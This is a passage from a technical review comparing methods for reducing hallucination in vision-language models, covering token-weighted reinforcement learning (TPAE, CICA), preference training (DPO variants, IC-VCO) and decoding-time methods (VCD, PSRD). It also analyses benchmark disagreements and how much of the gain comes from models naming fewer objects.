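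### Learning from the model's correct answers

*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) combines dependence on the image with the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model is unsure of the next token. Zhang and Liao sampled 12,800 solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 128 for each of 100 questions. In correct solutions, entropy fell as dependence rose, so seeing the image resolved the model's uncertainty. In wrong solutions, entropy stayed high however much the prediction depended on the image, so the model was using the image without getting the information it needed.

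The method, TPAE, uses the correct answers in each group as a reference. For every distinct token, such as "angle", it calculates the usual range of dependence and entropy in those answers. It then penalises tokens outside that range by at most 0.5. A token five standard deviations from the centre loses 0.38, so if a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, that token gets 1.35. Tokens inside the range keep their original advantage, so TPAE doesn't reward dependence for its own sake.

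In the wrong solutions, 7.64% of tokens were more than three standard deviations from the mean. Annotators examined 200 of these tokens, each from a different solution, and classified 68.5% as perception errors, 18.8% as reasoning errors and 3.7% as harmless. The high error rate is encouraging, but a comparison with ordinary tokens from the same solutions would show how much of it is due to selecting these outliers.

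Adding TPAE to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 43.9% to 47.6%, and adding it to DAPO raised the average from 45.0% to 48.7%. The gains for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B were 2.3 and 2.5 points.

The table lists results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from four of these studies. Each study used its own benchmarks and scoring, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Study | GRPO | DAPO | VPPO | The study's own method |
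|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | 53.1% | 55.0% | 57.5% | (VPPO) |
| PRPO | 56.9% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| TPAE | 43.9% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% |

DAPO matches or beats GRPO in every row except PRPO's, where it scores six points lower. On MathVerse, DAPO scores 55.6% in the PRPO study and 68.3% in the VPPO study, which used the same model and training set. Something must have gone wrong with the PRPO study's DAPO baseline, so we can learn little from PRPO's 12-point lead over it. PRPO's 1.7-point lead over VPPO is the more useful comparison.

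When Cho, Park and Park retrained VPPO (last row), it beat GRPO by only 0.03 points, and by 0.18 points with the 3-billion-parameter model. They made one pass over a smaller set of geometry problems and updated only small added matrices, so the set-up may not have suited VPPO. They were also testing a competing method. Still, the benefit of weighting by dependence evidently varies with the training conditions.

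MSPO addresses a problem shared by VPPO, PGPO and PRPO, which all multiply the advantage by a weight even when the advantage is negative. If a model reads an angle correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake, the tokens for the angle get some of the largest penalties. MSPO instead trains the vision encoder on separate questions about visible facts, and the rest of the model on the final answer. This requires a set of questions and answers about each image, which a GPT-5.6 model wrote.

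### CICA and the single-image shortcut

The most thorough test of a token signal comes from a study of questions about several images. In November 2026, Cho and colleagues, a different group, examined 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks and found that one image or the question alone was enough to answer 24.2% of them. They built the ASTERISM benchmark from 18,700 questions that need more than one image. The strongest model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.9% on a hard subset.

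Models often rely on a single image even when a question requires several. On ASTERISM, 75% to 85% of three open models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when it could see only one of the images. Choosing wrong options at random would have produced a match about half the time. GRPO does not discourage this, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used one image or combined several.

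CICA (cross-image credit assignment) measures what the other images add to each token. It computes the token's log-probability with all images, and again with each image alone, and subtracts the highest of the single-image values:

$$g_i = \log p(y_i \mid \text{all images}) - \max_k\, \log p(y_i \mid \text{image } k \text{ only})$$

Suppose the question is whether the cups in two photographs have the same colour, and the model writes that the first is red and the second is blue, so they are different.

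| Token | Both images | First only | Second only | No image | $g$ | Gain over no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 95% | 94% | 30% | 30% | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| "different" | 90% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The word "red" depends heavily on the images, but the first photograph alone is enough to predict it, so $g$ is close to zero. Predicting "different" takes both photographs, so its $g$ is higher. A comparison with no image would instead rank "red" above "different". Comparing with the average single image would not separate the two words well either, because the second photograph gives no support for "red", which lowers the average. CICA therefore picks the best single image separately for each token.

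The next step turns $g$ into a weight on the advantage:

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{b}{2}\big(h_i - \bar h\big), \qquad h_i = \tanh\frac{g_i - \bar g}{T}$$

Bars denote averages over the answer, $b$ is a strength below 1, and $T$ sets how quickly the weights respond. The tanh function keeps $h$ between −1 and 1, so every weight stays between 1 − $b$ and 1 + $b$. This prevents an extreme token from dominating the update and keeps any token's update from changing direction. For example, if an answer has one token like "different" and three like "red", with $b$ = 0.8 and $T$ = 0.5, "different" gets a weight of 1.29 and the others get 0.90 each, which still add up to 4. "Different" therefore gets more of the reward in a correct answer and more of the penalty in a wrong one.

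Cho and colleagues trained three models on 49,000 questions. CICA raised the ASTERISM score from 40.7 to 46.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 58.7 to 61.3 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 65.7 to 70.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The best of five other reinforcement learning methods, three of them designed for visual input, reached 43.6, 59.0 and 67.1 on the same data. CICA's extra computation takes about 9% of a training step on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

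### Why shuffling the scores is a strong test

A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that a token signal works as described, because a new method changes many things at once, such as the size of the updates and how long each answer keeps influencing training. Its developers also usually spend more time tuning it than the baseline. Cho and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the values of $g$ among the tokens before computing the weights. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column is the gain over GRPO with all images visible minus the gain with one image visible, so it shows whether the model got better at combining images.

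| Training | ASTERISM score | Extra gain from seeing all images |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.7 | – |
| CICA with shuffled scores | 41.3 | −1.0 |
| CICA, no weights on wrong answers | 44.1 | +1.5 |
| CICA, compared with no image | 44.4 | +0.8 |
| CICA, compared with the average single image | 45.6 | +2.2 |
| CICA | 46.7 | +5.0 |

The shuffled run uses the same data, reward and set of scores as CICA but breaks the link between each score and its token, and the whole improvement disappears. Apart from chance variation between runs, the 5.4-point difference between the two must therefore come from giving weight to the right tokens. A similar comparison with VPPO's random filter gives a difference of 2.3 points. TPO's closest equivalent is the reversed reward, which can't isolate the choice of tokens because it also changes the direction of training.

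The input that a method compares with the full input determines what the model learns to use. The version of CICA that compares with no image is the closest to PGPO's measure. It gained 2.7 points over GRPO, while full CICA gained 5.0, so weighting visually dependent tokens helps accuracy. But it hardly improved the model's use of several images together, because it also rewards tokens that one image is enough to explain.

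Weighting the penalty towards certain tokens in wrong answers could penalise correct perception, but it helped on balance, with a score of 46.7 compared with 44.1 without those weights. However, these tokens combine information from several images, and are perhaps more often the cause of a wrong answer than a number copied correctly from a diagram.

CICA does not directly help when the input is a single photograph. The best single image is then the full input, so $g$ is zero for every token, all weights are 1, and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. Reducing hallucination in descriptions of one photograph would need a different reference input for comparison, such as no image or the photograph with one object removed.

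### What these results say about hallucination

VPPO, PGPO, PRPO, TPAE and CICA all learn from final answers that a program can check. Their reward isn't available for a request such as "Describe this image", which has no single correct answer. The reward also doesn't penalize false statements that precede a correct answer. If a model describes a fork that isn't there and then counts the cups correctly, it still gets the full reward, and a higher weight on visual tokens doesn't guarantee that "fork" gets less of the credit.

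The main benchmarks for VPPO, PGPO, PRPO and TPAE test reasoning and don't measure hallucination in free descriptions. VPPO's results on everyday visual questions suggest a small effect at most. It averaged 65.9% on two such tests, compared with 65.4% for DAPO and 61.4% for the untrained model. AFS, which takes its rewards from the model's layers, is the exception among the reinforcement learning methods because it improved captions directly.

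CICA trained only on questions with several images, but it improved the POPE scores of all three models and kept or raised their scores on nine other single-image benchmarks. *PEAR* (2026), which introduces another method of reweighting tokens, reports POPE F1 scores of 85.8 for both MM-Eureka-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B, two models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and 86.8 for a model trained with GRPO. Differences of a point mean little because POPE has label errors, and even a clear gain would not show that a model stops adding absent objects to its descriptions.

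## How the methods compare and what they cost

Papers on preference training usually compare a new method with published figures for older ones, which other groups obtained with different preference pairs, prompts and judges. The fairest comparison so far comes from Deng and colleagues, who retrained five earlier methods alongside their own IC-VCO on the same data. They had an interest in the outcome, and their benchmarks need only short answers, so they didn't test long descriptions. Other studies have found that when models trained to hallucinate less write long descriptions, they often name far fewer of the objects in a picture.

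### Six methods on the same data

Deng and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision. They fine-tuned each model on chosen answers, then trained it with each preference method for one pass, using β = 0.1 and the same learning rate. They did this once with about 21,400 examples whose second image was synthetic, and once with their own edited images. The scores are averages over HallusionBench, AMBER's yes/no questions, CRPE, BLINK and R-Bench, which tests robustness to corrupted images.

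| Training | Interleave, synthetic images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, synthetic images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| MDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
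| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Every method improved the average, but the table has no row for fine-tuning alone, so some of the gain in the DPO row may come from that step. The SymMPO runs left out one of the method's loss terms, which would have needed extra annotations.

The choice of method matters on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. With edited images, plain DPO gains 1.3 points, MDPO and SymMPO about 3, and IC-VCO 4.2. On LLaVA-OneVision, plain DPO gains 3.6 points, and the other four older methods score within 0.3 points of it. Deng and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so the order of those five means little. Nearly two thirds of DPO's gain on that model comes from HallusionBench.

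IC-VCO comes first in all four columns, but its lead doesn't always come from the same benchmark. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images, more than two thirds of its lead over SymMPO comes from BLINK (49.4 against 45.2). Several BLINK tasks involve more than one image, and IC-VCO is the only method here that trains on two images at once, so practice with multi-image input may explain part of the difference. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited images, the lead comes from R-Bench, and IC-VCO has the lowest HallusionBench scores of the six methods.

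Some methods also lost accuracy on attribute questions, which the averages don't show. Plain DPO lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions from 80.0% to 76.9% with synthetic images and to 78.2% with edited ones. V-DPO and S-VCO lowered it too. MDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO, which all include an anchor loss by design, raised it slightly. That fits the earlier ablation, in which IC-VCO lost its gain on attributes when trained without the anchor.

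On LLaVA-OneVision, eleven of the twelve runs lowered both R-Bench scores, by as much as 3.5 points. The exception was IC-VCO with edited images. R-Bench scores rose in every run on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, so preference training doesn't always make a model less robust to bad images. But LLaVA-OneVision started at least ten points higher on that benchmark, and its scores had more room to fall.

### When the benchmarks disagree

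The next table, from Ko and colleagues, compares released and retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It includes the topic-level method of He and colleagues (2024), which splits the model's answers into topics and replaces each topic's text with the best or worst version from the model's other answers, so the chosen and rejected answers stay close to the model's own wording. MM-Vet tests abilities such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, and TextVQA tests reading text in photographs.

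| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object | HallusionBench, single questions | MM-Vet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 46.9% | 31.0 | 58.2% |
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 30.9% | 47.7% | 30.6 | 56.7% |
| POVID | 33.4% | 28.7% | 46.6% | 31.8 | 56.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.8% | 15.7% | 35.4% | 29.9 | 55.1% |
| Topic-level method | 5.6% | 20.5% | 40.1% | 25.7 | 55.3% |
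| SENTINEL | 5.9% | 14.9% | 47.5% | 33.4 | 58.2% |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 13.8% | 47.0% | 33.4 | 58.2% |

The topic-level method ranks second on Object HalBench, but it does worse than RLAIF-V on AMBER and lowers MM-Vet by 5.3 points, a sixth of the original score. RLAIF-V loses 11 points on HallusionBench. SENTINEL and C²-DPO reach equally low hallucination rates without these losses, so the losses are avoidable. Both train on SENTINEL's single-sentence pairs, which may disrupt the model less than pairs of whole answers.

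Two benchmarks that both count objects in descriptions can give opposite results. When Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with plain DPO, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 16.1% to 6.0%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 35.5% to 39.9%, although the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 6.2% to 4.2%.

Longer descriptions could explain the mismatch between the two benchmarks. If each mention had the same independent chance of being wrong, the average description would have to grow from about 7 object mentions to about 12. Ko and colleagues report neither length nor coverage, so this is only a guess. The baseline may also be wrong, because their table gives the same AMBER rate, 35.5%, for the untrained Qwen2-VL-2B and the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The mismatch doesn't depend on that figure alone, though, because RDPO,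 the variant that corrects for answer length, reached 3.4% on Object HalBench and 38.7% on AMBER in the same study.

Human judgements don't settle which benchmark to trust. For *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, annotators counted the hallucinations in the output of four models, with 50 images per model. The correlation between their counts and CHAIR_i ranged from −0.32 to 0.04. Part of the problem is that CHAIR_i is a proportion and the annotators gave a count. Using the raw number of hallucinated objects raised the correlation to 0.32 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it stayed negative for Qwen3-VL-8B (−0.24). The study's own measure, which also covers attributes and relations, correlated only weakly with the annotators' counts (0.22 to 0.33).

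The same study tested four mitigation methods in conversations about 200 images. Only RLAIF-V consistently hallucinated less than its base model, while the other three did about as well as their base models or worse. RLAIF-V's poor score on HallusionBench, which includes charts and optical illusions, is therefore a poor predictor of how it performs in a conversation about a photograph.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer objects

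In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the drop in hallucination comes from naming fewer objects. The study used four publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO, the last of which was trained on pairs ranked using CHAIR.

All four models named fewer of the objects in 500 COCO photographs than the base model did. A fair comparison would give the base model the same coverage, and Lee achieved this by making it stop earlier. A model ends its answer by choosing a special end token. Adding a constant *b* to that token's logit at every step makes the answer end at the first point where

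$$\log p(\text{end}) + b \;\ge\; \max_{w \neq \text{end}} \log p(w)$$

Suppose that after "a bowl of broccoli." the model gives the end token a probability of 5% and the best continuation 90%. The log-probabilities are −3.0 and −0.1, so a *b* of 3 ends the caption there without changing the model's vision. Because the software always picks the most likely token, Lee could generate each caption once and work out where any positive *b* would have cut it.

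| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Words | Kinds of object named | Share of the CHAIR_i gain that early stopping reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 | unstable |

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIR_i by 11.0 points. Stopping the base model early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage gave a CHAIR_i of about 7.6%, which leaves 4.3 points of the drop unexplained by early stopping. The stopping share, the fraction of the drop that early stopping accounts for, is therefore 1 − 4.25/10.99 = 61%. HA-DPO's original gain was too small for this ratio to mean much. On a second set of 500 photographs, the stopping shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR, and all three methods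 kept a gain beyond early stopping that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results are similar on a score that combines precision and coverage of distinct objects. The score was 76.9 before training and ranged from 75.7 to 78.7 afterwards. None of the four models improved significantly on either set of photographs, and CSR lost 2.0 points on the second.

These results also depend on the benchmark. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.8 points. Early stopping reproduced just 20% of RLAIF-V's gain on that benchmark, but all of CSR's.

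#### Why controlling for length misses this

The usual check for this problem, comparing captions of equal length, would have missed most of the effect here. When Lee matched the number of words instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced between 0% and 22% of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the base model's but name a third fewer kinds of object. The trained models use the remaining words to describe things they have already mentioned.

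Lee also did the reverse, lowering the end token's logit to make the three trained models write more. They recovered only 2% to 9% of the coverage they had lost, and about 95% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. Stopping sooner gives the base model much of the same benefit, but the trained models had also learned to avoid naming certain objects, however long the caption.

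The real objects that the trained models leave out are mostly those the base model mentions late. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the base model's list and 36% to 51% of those in the last third. Hallucinations also cluster late in the list, so the base model can avoid many of them without preference training by stopping early.

The omissions are selective, which counts in favour of training. Of the objects that the base model named and these three models left out, only about 40% were really in the picture, compared with 73% of all the objects the base model named. Lee then added sentences such as "There is also a cup in the image" for the omitted objects that the base model had named with high confidence. This brought coverage to within a point of the base model's. The share of distinct objects that were hallucinated was then 21.6% for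 RLAIF-V, 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8% for CSR, against 26.9% for the base model, so only RLAIF-V kept a sizeable advantage.

This trade-off may still suit visually impaired readers who value a correct description over a complete one, but most of the drop in these models' CHAIR_i shouldn't count as better vision. The study covers one base model and one prompt. Its early-stopped captions are also shorter than the trained models' captions at the same coverage, so the two sets of captions may differ in usefulness.

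Two other papers support this pattern. *Less is More* (2024) reduced hallucination by changing only what a model learns about when to stop. It removed the 20% of training examples that most discouraged the model from ending its answers, which cut the share of captions with a hallucination by 23.7% in relative terms. Removing the examples that least discouraged stopping instead nearly doubled the length of the model's answers, even though the average length of the training answers stayed the same. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports lower coverage for its training method and describes this as usual for the field.

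#### Answering "no" more often

Answering "no" more often on yes/no questions is the equivalent of naming fewer objects. RLAIF-V scored 3.4 to 5.6 points below the base model on POPE's three sets of questions. Lee shifted the base model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" by a constant until it answered "yes" as often as the trained model. For each of the four trained models, the shifted base model's POPE accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's. Lee therefore recommends reporting the share of "yes" answers alongside POPE accuracy.

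The models retained their general ability better. Lee found no significant change for any of the four on MMStar, a test of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without the image.

### Newer base models

Most of these results come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Lim et al. and Lee still used it in 2026, probably because so many released checkpoints and published scores are based on it.

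Newer models start with fewer hallucinations, so there is less to remove. In the study by Ko and colleagues, training on SENTINEL's pairs lowered the Object HalBench rate from 52.7% to 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 16.1% to 2.5% on Qwen2-VL-2B. The drops were 47 and 14 points, but the relative reductions were similar, at 89% and 84%. Other methods are less effective on newer models, as the AMBER results for P²-DPO and TPO on Qwen models showed.

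In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the stronger LLaVA-OneVision gained as much from IC-VCO as LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave did (about 4.3 points), but the gap between methods was smaller on the stronger model. If that holds more widely, a developer with a good base model has less reason to focus on the choice of loss and more reason to focus on the preference pairs.

Companies that release models have also used preference training. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by one pass of DPO on image and text data. Academic results on Qwen2.5-VL therefore measure the effect of a further round of preference training. The developers of InternVL3 (2025), who mainly wanted to improve reasoning, combined DPO with two other losses. One judges each answer separately, and the other is ordinary training on the chosen answer, which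 acts much like an anchor. InternVL3.5 added online reinforcement learning after this stage, and Qwen3-VL's post-training combines fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. The developers of MiniCPM-V, a family of small models, have used RLAIF-V specifically to reduce hallucination.

### Changing the decoding instead

Some methods change how the software picks each token without changing the model. Contrastive methods such as VCD and M3ID amplify the image's effect on each prediction, and OPERA penalises attention patterns that tend to precede hallucinations. These methods need no preference pairs, and a developer can turn them off.

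Published results for VCD conflict even on the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ko and colleagues report that VCD raises the AMBER hallucination rate from 35.5% to 39.8%. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowers the rate from 36.4% to 27.8%, while coverage falls from 51.0% to 46.5%. On Object HalBench, VCD has almost no effect in either paper, lowering the rate by 1.4 points in the first and raising it by 2.5 in the second. RLAIF-V's rate on that benchmark is at or below 10.5% in both.

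Contrastive decoding also did poorly in independent tests. Shin tried several versions on captions, and none reduced hallucination. Contrasting with a missing image significantly raised the share of hallucinated mentions and, when applied at every token, also shortened captions by 16%.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared six decoding-time methods on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, methods with lower hallucination rates generally also had lower coverage, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. With VCD and M3ID, the model mentioned more objects but also hallucinated more. Only CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination on CHAIR without losing coverage, and both come from the same research group as the comparison.

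The six methods did little for general ability. Of 18 results on MMStar's questions about fine detail, only two improved by more than a percentage point, and most got worse. These scores should have risen if the methods had made the models better at using detail in the images.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same trade-off. Its intervention cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered coverage from 78% to 70%. When both models were limited to 64 tokens, the share of captions with a hallucination still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%. However, the captions differed in length even under this limit, averaging 27.9 words for the altered model and 49.5 for the original.

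This kind of intervention often has only a small effect on newer models. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text. This reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3. The reduction was larger for Mantis, an older model, at almost ten percentage points.

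#### Checking phrases during writing

The strongest decoding-time results come from methods that train a separate model to check the text. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates most at the start of each new phrase, when it has to choose what to mention next. Their method, PSRD, therefore works phrase by phrase:

1. A small model based on CLIP scores how well the new phrase matches the image. It learned from LLaVA's own judgements about which phrases are true.
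2. If the score is too low, the software tries the five most likely first words for the phrase and keeps the best-scoring version.
3. If that version is still below the threshold, the software applies VCD to the phrase with increasing strength, up to a limit.

PSRD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 10.1%, about the same rate as RLAIF-V. On AMBER, PSRD lowered the hallucination rate from 36.4% to 20.1%, but coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2%. RLAIF-V did better on both measures, with a hallucination rate of 16.0% and coverage of 50.2%. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, PSRD reduced coverage from 55.8% to 45.3%, a loss of nearly a fifth, though Zhang and colleagues call it slight.

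MRGD, which also uses trained reward models to guide decoding, is the one exception in their tables. It lowered the AMBER rate to 21.9% and raised coverage to 62.5%. Training its two reward models requires a large amount of annotated data, so it lacks the main practical advantage of decoding-time methods. Its results suggest that coverage falls because of what most methods reward, and that rewarding models for naming real objects can offset this.

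Preference training requires extra computation only once, and often a modest amount. Ko and colleagues trained their models on four RTX 4090 graphics cards, which are sold for gaming. After training, the model answers as fast as before. Decoding-time methods, however, add computation to every answer. VCD processes a second image input for each token, and PSRD, at its most accurate setting, takes four times as long as M3ID.
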